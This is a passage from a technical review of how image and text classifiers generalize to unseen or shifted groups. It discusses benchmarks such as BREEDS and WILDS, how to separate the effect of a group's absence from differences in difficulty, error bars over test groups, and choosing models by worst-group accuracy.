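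This version is rarely useful for a new hospital. If the hospital's slides have a distinctive colour, an observer can tell nearly all of them from the training slides, and the distance is close to 1. The distance is smaller if it counts only the differences that could affect the type of model in use. But a divergence that compares only the inputs misses any change in the labels, and two hospitals could have identical images but different rules for what counts as a tumour.

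Estimating the divergence also requires at least some unlabelled data from the new group. Until such data exist, researchers can only assume how large the divergence is.

### An invariant relation between features and label

The remaining assumption is that some set of features has the same relation to the label in every group. Muandet and colleagues consider this reasonable for blood cells, since a cell's type depends on its chemistry in much the same way in every patient. They allow the relation to vary smoothly between groups, but acknowledge that it differs substantially in many applications, and that it is then unclear how to generalize to unseen groups.

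A model may not learn a relation even if it is stable across groups. Piratla distinguishes features with a stable relation to the label from features whose relation to it is incidental to particular groups. Ordinary training uses both if both help on the training data. Muandet and colleagues describe a separate problem with models that can only approximate the true relation. Such a model fits the relation best where training inputs are common, and a new group may have most of its inputs elsewhere.

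A small example from Piratla's thesis shows how several groups can expose an unstable feature. Three groups share three features, and the best linear classifier for each group gives them these weights:

| Group | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two features work the same way in every group, while the third reverses direction in the first group. A classifier for new groups should therefore ignore the third feature. With data from only the second and third groups, all three features would look equally reliable, however many examples there were. Adding a hundred more groups like the second would not change this, so the variety of groups matters as well as their number.

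Error rates can differ between groups even when the relation between inputs and labels is perfectly stable. For example, a new hospital may send more borderline cases, which are hard to classify under any rule. Li and colleagues note that if a model's loss were the same in every group, the standard deviation in their margin would be zero, and the bound on the average would also hold for each new group.

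### BREEDS: new subclasses of familiar classes

New hospitals and cameras differ from old ones in many ways at once. BREEDS, a benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues, isolates one kind of difference by building all its tests from ImageNet.

ImageNet has a thousand specific classes, such as individual dog breeds. Santurkar and colleagues arranged them in a hierarchy of broader "superclasses", starting from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They had to alter the hierarchy by hand because WordNet groups things by meaning instead of appearance, so that umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings". They then randomly split each superclass's subclasses into a training half and a test half, using the superclasses as labels in both. For example, a model learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, and must then recognize polar bears and brown bears as bears.

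The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The number in each task's name is its number of superclasses.

| Task | Subclasses per superclass | Accuracy on seen subclasses | Accuracy on unseen subclasses | Drop in points | Accuracy on unseen subclasses after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38 | 77.6% |
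| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34 | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46 | 76.6% |

In most cases, the networks tested lost more than 30 points of accuracy on unseen subclasses. Networks that were more accurate on seen subclasses also tended to keep a larger fraction of that accuracy on unseen ones. The tasks differ in their number of classes and amount of training data, so the drops do not show which kind of object generalizes worst. Some of the non-living superclasses do look demanding, though. For example, a model learns "timepiece" from digital watches and stopwatches and is then tested on digital clocks and parking meters.

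To check that the tests were fair, Santurkar and colleagues gave a simpler version to paid annotators. Each annotator saw example images from two unnamed superclasses, then sorted images of unseen subclasses into the two. The annotators were only slightly less accurate on unseen subclasses than on seen ones, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. The best network, scored on pairs of superclasses in the same way, beat the annotators on seen subclasses but did worse than them on unseen ones. This comparison probably favors people somewhat, because the subclasses were new only to the network. Hiding the names makes prior knowledge harder to use, but most adults have seen polar bears before.

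Part of the lost accuracy comes from the network's last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. When Santurkar and colleagues retrained only this layer on images of the test subclasses, ResNet-50 recovered between 58 and 81 percent of the lost accuracy, depending on the task. Its features evidently contained much of the information needed to classify the new subclasses, but the original last layer had learned to use it only for the old ones. Networks trained entirely on the test subclasses did better still, so the features also account for some of the loss. The retrained figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the learning rate for retraining that gave the best test accuracy.

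The size of the drop also depends on how much the test subclasses differ from the training ones. Santurkar and colleagues made alternative splits in which the training and test subclasses were either close together or far apart in the hierarchy. Accuracy on seen subclasses hardly changed between these splits, but accuracy on unseen ones was considerably lower when they were far from the training subclasses. The difficulty of unseen groups can therefore vary widely, even with the same images and superclasses.

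### When an unseen group is easier than a seen one

At the near end of that range, a new group can be almost as easy as the training data. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each angle in turn and trained on the other five. Accuracy was about 99 percent for each of the four middle angles, which lie between training angles. For the two end angles, which required the model to go beyond the range it had seen, accuracy was 95.6 and 96.7 percent, or roughly three to four times as many errors. Piratla also points out that training on more groups reduces the distance from a test group to its nearest training group.

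In the earlier example with three groups, some new groups must be easier than a seen one. Suppose 95 percent of a new group's examples are an equal mixture of the first two groups, where the error rates are 5 and 10 percent, and the other 5 percent are unlike anything in training. Even if the model gets all the unfamiliar examples wrong, its error on the new group is 0.95 × 7.5 + 5, or about 12 percent, compared with 30 percent on the third group, which it trained on.

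Groups seen in training can still be very hard. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, models classify whether a person has blond hair, and blond men make up only about 1 percent of the data. Jo and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 94.9 percent average accuracy on this task but 47.7 percent on the worst group. On their version of Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 3.4 percent, far below chance, although all four groups appeared in training. In both cases, testing on held-out examples from the training groups would have revealed the problem before deployment.

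### When a known group changes

The ceiling for seen groups holds only while the content of each group stays the same. A small change raises the ceiling by a limited amount. If the third group in the running example changes by a total variation distance of 0.1, for instance, its error could rise from 30 to 40 percent. If the change is large, the ceiling no longer limits the error.

Jo and colleagues tested this by altering the rarest group in three datasets while keeping its label and attribute the same. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the rarest group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. They compared Group DRO with their own method, which also allows for changes inside each group. Their method shifts the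 network's internal features for each example slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It shifts them further for small groups, whose training examples are less likely to be representative.

| Dataset | Group DRO, same content | Group DRO, changed content | Jo and colleagues' method, same content | Jo and colleagues' method, changed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
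| Colored MNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. On CelebA, Group DRO lost almost 30 points even though the test contained no new groups under the usual definition. Some of that loss may have other causes, since removing the men with glasses also left fewer blond men to train on. The Waterbirds row uses corrected labels because three species are mislabeled in the original dataset. With the original labels, Group DRO's score rose from 90.6 to 91.7 percent after the change, so the change appeared to help.

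The CelebA result would be less surprising if groups were defined more finely. If the definition included glasses, blond men with glasses would be a group with no training examples. The change within a known group would then count as an unseen combination of familiar attributes.

In other cases, finer groups would turn such a change back into reweighting. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with six groups defined by race and income. Their training set had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test set kept the natural proportions. Group DRO reached 56 percent worst-group accuracy and their own method, which also allows for changes inside groups, reached 61 percent, a difference about the size of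 the variation between runs. Every level of education occurs in training, so dividing the groups by education as well could restore the ceiling if no cell were empty. But the smallest of the six groups has only 501 people before that division, so the error estimates for its smallest cells would be very rough.

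## Measuring what a group's absence costs

A model usually does worse at a new hospital than on held-out data from its training hospitals. The difference between the two scores combines the effect of leaving the new hospital out of training with any difference in how hard the slides are to classify. Separating these effects requires a third score, from a model tested on the same new-hospital slides but trained with data from that hospital.

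### Absence and difficulty

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, write the raw gap as a sum. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on a source group, ST the same model's score on a target group absent from its training data, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target group. Then

SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST)

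The first bracket compares the two groups when each has its own model, so it measures how much they differ in difficulty. The second changes only the training data, so it measures how much performance drops when a group is absent from training.

Suppose a model trained on group A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a raw gap of 15 points in each case. If a model trained on B scores 80 on B, then 10 of those points come from B being harder and 5 from its absence from the training data. If a model trained on C scores only 70 on C, absence explains none of the gap, because the model trained on A does better on C. The raw gap can also miss a loss caused by absence. If the model trained on C scores 85 on A, it does 15 points better there than on C, but still 5 points worse than the model trained on A.

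Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 such shifts on seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty explained 83 percent of the variance in the raw gap on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 27 percent on finding opinions about particular features of a product. Some of this relationship is automatic, because the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms that add up to the raw gap. On the product task, RoBERTa-large averaged 73.3 on the groups it trained on and 49.4 on the others. Difficulty cannot explain that average gap, because every group served equally often as source and target, so the differences in difficulty cancel out.

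### Five reference scores

Koh and colleagues make the same argument for the WILDS benchmark, with wheat as an example. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder for any model to tell apart. Koh and colleagues describe five settings that can provide a reference score to compare with the official test result.

| Reference setting | Training data | Test data | What the gap measures |
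|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test groups only | Test groups | Absence, if both training sets are equally large |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test groups | Test groups | Absence, usually understated |
| Train-to-train | Training groups | New examples from the training groups | Absence plus difference in difficulty |
| Average | Training groups | All groups pooled, instead of the worst one | Spread between groups, whatever its cause |
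| Random split | Random sample of all the data | Another random sample | Effect of splitting by group, plus difference in difficulty |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but it needs as many labelled examples from the test groups as the official training set contains, and none of the ten datasets has enough. Mixed-to-test needs far fewer, because the test-group examples are only added to the usual training data or replace part of it. It tends to underestimate how much a group's absence hurts performance, since the model must fit both the training and test groups and may see few examples from the test groups. It also shows whether one model can fit both. Koh and colleagues left out a gene-regulation dataset partly because no model they trained could handle all its cell types at once.

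Train-to-train is the easiest comparison to run because both scores come from the same model. It works best when a dataset has many groups and they are assigned to the test set at random, since neither the training groups nor the test groups are then likely to be much harder. Koh and colleagues use it for the camera traps in iWildCam and for Py150, a code-completion dataset whose groups are software repositories. The Py150 split is not fully random, however, because every repository from the model's pretraining data was put in the training set.

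In OGB-MolPCBA, the task is to predict the biological activity of molecules, which are grouped by "scaffold" into clusters with a similar structure. Each test scaffold has only one molecule, so it can't be divided between training and test, and the comparison uses a random split instead. Many test molecules in the random split also have scaffolds that are absent from training, which probably makes the measured gap too small.

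When retraining is impossible, an evaluator can analyse the existing model's losses. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a change in loss into three parts: more examples of a hard but familiar kind, a changed relation between features and outcome, and poor results on examples that were rare or missing in training. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds confidence intervals to this kind of analysis, but assumes that the inputs in the two datasets overlap. Slides from a hospital with a distinctive stain could violate that assumption. Restricting the analysis to inputs that occur in both datasets would restore the overlap, but would exclude the slides that make the hospital new.

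### Adding the missing group to the training data

Five WILDS datasets have mixed-to-test results, which the table shows next to the raw train-to-train gap. RxRx1 contains microscope images of human cells, grouped by experimental batch, and the task is to identify the genetic treatment the cells received. In PovertyMap, a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and the score is the correlation with survey data.

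| Dataset and score | Group absent from training | Some of its data in training | Mixed-to-test gap | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 71.0 | 82.9 | 11.9 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 39.8 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| GlobalWheat, mean session accuracy | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 53.0 | 57.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 48.6 | 16.3 | 26.0 |
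| PovertyMap, overall correlation | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. That slide contained roughly 5,000 patches, about 6 percent of the hospital's total, while the three training hospitals supplied some 302,000. Moving it raised the test hospital's share of the training data from zero to less than 2 percent, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points. Results varied widely across the ten training runs in each setting, so this difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

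The mixed model still falls about 10 points short of the 93.2 percent at the training hospitals. Some of that gap may exist because the test hospital's slides are harder to classify. But the model trained on only one slide from that hospital, which is a small sample, and the overlapping patches described earlier probably inflate the 93.2 percent.

In RxRx1, the raw gap is too small because the held-out images from the training batches include more cells of a type that the model classifies badly, which lowers the reference score. The mixed-to-test gap may be too large. The laboratory photographed each well at two sites, and the mixed training set contains one photo of each well in the test batches, while the test set contains the other. Some of the 9.9 points may therefore come from training on the same wells, which would not help the model classify new wells from a familiar batch.

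For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues put half the images from each test session into training, removed an equal number of European images, and tested both models on the remaining half. Four sessions show how much the result can vary:

| Photo session | Session absent | Session in training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (one of four) | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
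| Maricopa, Arizona, 2 April | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, 20 March | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

The Canadian session scores 61.1 points higher than the 20 March Arizona session when both are absent from training and 43.6 points higher when both are present, so most of the gap remains after training on them. Koh and colleagues point to strong contrast in the Arizona photos and wheat heads hidden under leaves. The Kansas sessions are not especially hard for a model trained on them, so their low scores are mostly due to their absence from training.

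On FMoW and PovertyMap, too, adding the missing groups to the training data improves results on those groups with little or no loss on the others. An FMoW model trained on a mix of early and late images scored 59.0 percent on the early test images, compared with 59.7 percent for one trained only on early images. On PovertyMap, training on images from all countries raised the rural correlation from 0.46 to 0.60 in the previously unseen countries and from 0.57 to 0.61 in the original training countries.

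Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops, so none of these gaps estimates the drop for a typical new group. For instance, they tried other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews and found that many caused only modest drops.

### The largest gap has no absent group

The main WILDS results for ordinary training (ERM) use four of the five reference settings:

| Dataset | Score | Reference setting | Reference | Official test | Gap |
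|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Mean session accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
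| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The largest accuracy gap in the table, 36.2 points, is on CivilComments, the only purely reweighted test. It can't be compared with the gaps for absent groups, because it is the difference between an average and the lowest of sixteen group scores. Measured the same way, the GlobalWheat gap would grow to 61 points, since the model averages 77.1 percent on held-out images from the training sessions and 16.0 percent on the worst unseen session.

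The rarity of toxic comments also affects the CivilComments figure. When Koh and colleagues gave the two labels equal weight in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2 percent, even though the training did not use the identities. Annotators may also disagree more often about comments that mention some identities, which would limit any model's score. A test-to-test comparison could measure this, but comments that mention Black people make up less than 4 percent of the training data, too few to train a good classifier on their own.

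Koh and colleagues could run such a comparison on records of police stops in New York, where a model predicts whether a stopped pedestrian has a weapon. They measured precision, the share of predicted weapons that were real, at a threshold that found 60 percent of all weapons. Precision was 0.135 for Black pedestrians and 0.362 for white pedestrians. A model trained on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, had a precision of 0.131 for Black pedestrians, so a shortage of training data from the group does not explain the disparity. The police stopped Black people on much weaker grounds, so those stopped were one-fifth as likely as stopped white people to have a weapon. Precision tends to be lower when fewer of the people stopped have weapons, so the score partly reflects how the police chose whom to stop.

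### When new groups widen the gaps between subgroups

A hybrid test can show whether moving from seen to unseen groups harms some subgroups more than others, if each subgroup has scores in both. FMoW provides these scores for five regions, in both seen and unseen years.

| Region | Accuracy, seen years | Accuracy, unseen years | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
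| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |

Africa has the second-highest accuracy in the seen years despite its small share of the training images, so the shortage of African images does not lower accuracy by itself. Oceania also has few training images, yet it remains the most accurate region in the unseen years. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure may differ more from that of the data-rich regions and may have changed more over the period. The African images also have a different mix of buildings, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. When the training data includes later images, the gap between average and worst-region accuracy shrinks from 20.7 to 8.8 points.

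In PovertyMap, testing on unseen rather than seen countries lowers the overall correlation by 0.04 and the lower of the urban and rural correlations by 0.12. The urban correlation is higher than the rural one in both cases, and the gap widens only from 0.09 to 0.13, while the individual correlations vary by 0.04 to 0.11 between the five sets of held-out countries.

On Amazon, by contrast, the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy barely widens for new subgroups. The model predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews, and each subgroup is an individual reviewer. For reviewers seen in training, accuracy is 74.7 percent on average and 57.3 percent for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, a gap of 17.4 points. For new reviewers, average accuracy is 2.8 points lower, at 71.9 percent, and 10th-percentile accuracy is 3.5 points lower, at 53.8 percent, which leaves a gap of 18.1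 points.

### Uncertainty from the number of test groups

Most of the standard deviations in WILDS are calculated across repeated training runs on the same split. More runs can make the average score at one test hospital very precise, but they provide no information about other hospitals. An error bar for scores at new hospitals has to include the variation between hospitals.

Suppose G test groups are random draws from a larger population, with m examples from each. The true accuracy of the groups varies around the population mean with standard deviation τ, and individual examples vary within a group with standard deviation σ. The measured accuracy of one group then has variance τ² + σ²/m. Averaging G independent groups divides this by G, so

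standard error = √(τ²/G + σ²/(Gm))

More examples per group reduce only the second term. Every row of the table below assumes a mean accuracy of 70 percent, a τ of 10 points and a test set of 10,000 images. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Test groups | Images per group | Between-group part | Within-group part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
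| 5 | 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 48 | about 208 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A formula that treated the images as independent would give about 0.5 points in every row. With five groups, the true 95 percent interval extends about 12 points on either side. This is wider than the standard error alone suggests, because the evaluator must also estimate τ from the same five scores. With one group, the data contain no information about τ.

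The 48 groups match the number of test cameras in iWildCam, but those cameras have very unequal numbers of images. If group g has a share w_g of the images, the between-group part of an image-level average is τ√(Σ_g w_g²). The camera with the most images in the dataset would account for a fifth of the test images if it were a test camera. If the other 47 shared the rest equally, the between-group part would be 2.3 points instead of 1.4, about the same as for 19 cameras with equal numbers of images.

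Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates such errors directly from the scores. It also works for the difference between two models on the same test set, which is what a mixed-to-test comparison needs. If d_ic is the difference between the models' scores on example i of group c, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of examples, then

standard error = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²)

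The formula for clustered standard errors adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so the estimated error is larger when deviations in a group go in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The formula needs many groups. With a single test hospital, the deviations add up to zero, so the estimated error is also zero, however uncertain the result for other hospitals may be.

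*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) derives intervals for scores such as F1, which are not simple averages over examples. The intervals are computed from the table of predicted and true labels, again treating each group as one unit. In simulations they had close to the intended coverage, while intervals that ignored the grouping were too narrow. The theory requires that no single group dominate the sample, but the cameras with the most images in iWildCam might do so.

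On GlobalWheat, pairing the two models' scores by session gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them. Accuracy on the 21 unseen sessions has a standard deviation of 16.8 points, so the average has a standard error of 3.7. If we treated the mixed-to-test average as coming from different sessions, the 13.7-point gap between the averages would have a standard error of 4.6. Taking the difference within each session first reduces this to 1.8, because a session that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

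Even a standard error of 1.8 points is probably too low, because the 21 sessions come from only five institutes, and eleven of them come from the University of Queensland. Averaging the gaps within each institute first gives a mean gap of 13.9 points with a standard error of 4.2, and a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 26 points. The data therefore support the conclusion that wheat detection is worse when a group is absent from training, but they provide little information about how much worse it would be at a new institute.

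### Average, worst group or percentile

An average over groups estimates the accuracy at a typical new group, and its expected value doesn't depend on how many groups the test contains. The lowest group score does. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, show that if the error rates of K groups are random draws from a uniform distribution between a and b, the expected highest error is

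(a + bK) / (K + 1)

If each group's error rate is drawn uniformly at random between 10 and 50 percent, the same model's expected worst-group accuracy is 70 percent with one test group, 57 percent with five and 51 percent with 48. Two worst-group scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same groups, or at least from similar numbers of groups of similar size.

A percentile doesn't keep falling as the test gains groups, but it takes many groups to estimate. With five hospitals, the 10th percentile would be roughly the accuracy at the worst hospital. Amazon has enough groups, with 1,334 test reviewers, but each has only 75 test reviews. According to Koh and colleagues, if the model were equally accurate for all reviewers, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4 percent. Chance alone would therefore produce about 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the 10th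 percentile.

Hwang and colleagues argue that averages are a poor guide when the goal is to do well in the worst possible environment. They propose adding a penalty for uneven results to the highest error:

worst error + (worst error − best error) / (N − 2)

Here N is the number of environments, each held out in turn. For example, colour might agree with the label 90, 85 and 80 percent of the time in three versions of Colored MNIST. A classifier that uses only colour would then have errors of 10, 15 and 20 percent, while one that uses only shape would have an error of 25 percent in all three. The colour classifier has both the lower average error and the lower worst error. The proposed measure gives 30 for colour and 25 for shape, so it ranks the shape classifier higher, and that is the one that would still work if the colours were reversed. But the measure uses only the highest and lowest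 errors, so one mislabelled or very small group can change the ranking. With so few groups, an evaluator should publish every group's score and number of examples, so that readers can see which group determined the result.

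## Choosing a model when the test groups are known

If every test group also occurs in training, an evaluator can set aside some of each group's examples for validation and estimate worst-group accuracy directly. The score used to select a model still matters, often more than the training method. Some methods can also get information about the groups from the validation set without this being reported in the comparison.

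### The procedure

Training produces many candidate models. Each combination of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) gives a different model, and each model has a series of *checkpoints*, or copies saved during training. A sound way to choose among them has five steps:

1. Put examples of every test group in the validation set and label each example with its group.
2. Fix the selection score before training.
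3. Compute every candidate's accuracy separately for each group.
4. Keep the candidate with the best score.
5. Retrain with the chosen settings and several random seeds, then report the results on a test set that played no part in the choice.

The score should match the goal: accuracy weighted by the groups' deployment shares if these are known, and worst-group accuracy if they are not.

Average validation accuracy can favour the wrong model. Suppose 95 percent of the validation examples come from a common group and 5 percent from a rare one. One model gets 98 percent right on the common group and 60 percent on the rare group, while a second gets 92 and 86 percent. Their averages are 96.1 and 91.7 percent, so selecting by average accuracy picks the first model, although its worst-group accuracy is 26 points lower.

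### The cost of selecting by average accuracy

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured this effect for seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and dataset, and used the validation set to choose both the combination and the epoch (the number of passes through the training data). The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, averaged over the four datasets.

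| Training method | Selection by worst-group accuracy | Selection by average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice (extra weight on an earlier model's errors) | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Reweighting classes | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
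| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Only one of the seven methods lost more than 20 points, although Yang and colleagues cite this work for a loss of that size. In some comparisons, the selection score mattered more than the training method. For example, ERM with worst-group selection beat Group DRO with average selection by 7.9 points. The top-ranked method also changed from Group DRO under worst-group selection to subsampling groups under average selection.

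Part of the lost accuracy comes from stopping at the wrong time. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues trained for 360 epochs, but the best model with reweighted groups came from about epoch 3 and the best Group DRO model from about epoch 6. With these methods, worst-group accuracy tends to peak early and then fall, so choosing a checkpoint by a score that misses the peak can give a much worse model. Subsampling groups, which discards examples until all groups are equally large, was more stable over long training. With only weak regularization and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, while Group DRO lost 10.3.

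Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. ERM scored 15.6 points higher when group labels in the validation set were used to select the model, and Group DRO, which also uses the labels in training, scored another 7.0 points higher. But the 15.6-point gain is relative to selecting by average accuracy, which is a weak alternative. A better selection criterion that doesn't need group labels would reduce the gain.

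### Selecting by class when group labels are missing

Yang and colleagues found such a score in *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst, which needs only the ordinary class labels. They used various validation scores to decide when to stop training, and compared the results with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set.

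Their main table covers six datasets, all with seen groups. On these, selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points relative to the oracle, and selecting by overall accuracy lost 15.0. The appendix adds three more datasets with seen groups and three with unseen groups, so the two kinds can be averaged separately. Each figure below is the average loss of test worst-group accuracy in points.

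| Selection score | Six datasets in the main table | All nine with seen groups | Three with unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 12.1 | 4.2 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy is therefore almost 10 points better than selecting by overall accuracy when the groups are seen, but less than 2 points better when they are unseen. For NICO++, one of the three unseen-group datasets, Yang and colleagues removed rare pairs of class and context from training but kept 25 images of each in the validation set. This let the selection use examples of the "unseen" groups, which real deployments don't have.

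Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy helps most when one class is much rarer than the other. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, about 90 percent of the images belong to one class, so a model can do poorly on the other class and still have high overall accuracy. Selection by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points on this dataset, while selection by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4. In MetaShift, which has nearly equal numbers of cats and dogs, the losses were 1.9 points for overall accuracy and 1.5 for worst-class accuracy.

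Worst-class accuracy can still be high when a model does poorly on a rare group within a class. Yang and colleagues built CXRMultisite so that 90 percent of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90 percent of the healthy patients from another. If a model detected 90 percent of the pneumonia cases from the first hospital but only 30 percent of the rest, its accuracy on pneumonia would be 84 percent. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points on this dataset, not much less than the 8.2 points lost by selecting on overall accuracy.

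Other scores that avoid group labels can lower worst-group accuracy. In an experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), one such selection rule lowered it by 12.6 points (interval 3.7 to 21.6) compared with a matched baseline, while raising average accuracy by 2.1 points.

### Information hidden in the validation set

A method that never receives a group label can still benefit from knowledge of the groups, because the proportions of the validation set may already reflect that knowledge. Waterbirds is a clear example. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists totals for the whole Waterbirds dataset, and subtracting the training counts gives the counts for the validation and test sets combined.

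| Group | Training | Validation and test together |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,722 (38.9%) |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 2,721 (38.9%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 775 (11.1%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 775 (11.1%) |

Outside the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A classifier that uses only the background would be right on 95 percent of the training images but on 50 percent of the other images. If the validation set has the same proportions as the test set, even average validation accuracy would reveal this problem. If the validation set were drawn from the training distribution instead, the classifier's validation accuracy would be about 95 percent.

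CelebA lacks this advantage because blond men make up about 0.9 percent of both its training images and its remaining images. This may be one reason why Yang and colleagues lost 18.6 points on CelebA but only 7.2 on Waterbirds when they selected models by overall accuracy.

Some methods go further and train on the validation data. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, trains a network with ERM and then refits its last layer on a balanced validation set. When Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, so that the method could balance only the classes, it reached 89.0 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A similar method that refits the last layer on class-balanced training data reached 76.3 percent. The two methods averaged 66.2 and 66.1 percent across all twelve datasets. The most likely explanation for the gap on Waterbirds is that balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation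 set also balances the backgrounds.

Tuning can also resemble training. The method in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adjusts continuous hyperparameters to reduce the worst-group loss on the validation set. Its estimates of the groups in the training data were often wrong, but validation worst-group accuracy was affected much less, apparently because labels in the validation set made up for much of the missing information.

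A comparison should state how each method uses group labels in training and validation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) does this with separate symbols for labels that a method ignores, uses for tuning and early stopping, or uses for training. If one method trains on validation examples, the others should be able to train on them too. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures the value of extra data.

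### Noise in small validation groups

A model's accuracy p on n independent validation examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In Waterbirds, each of the two waterbird groups has about 133 validation images, assuming again that the validation and test sets have the same proportions. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error for each of these groups is about 3.5 percentage points.

Picking the best of many candidates inflates the winning score. If 50 candidates all had a true accuracy of 80 percent and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 88 percent. Real candidates are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the inflation would be about 4 points instead of 8. In either case, the winner's validation score is too high to serve as its final result.

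Noise can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 84 percent on the rare group and another has 80 percent. With 130 images and independent errors, the weaker candidate would score higher about one time in five.

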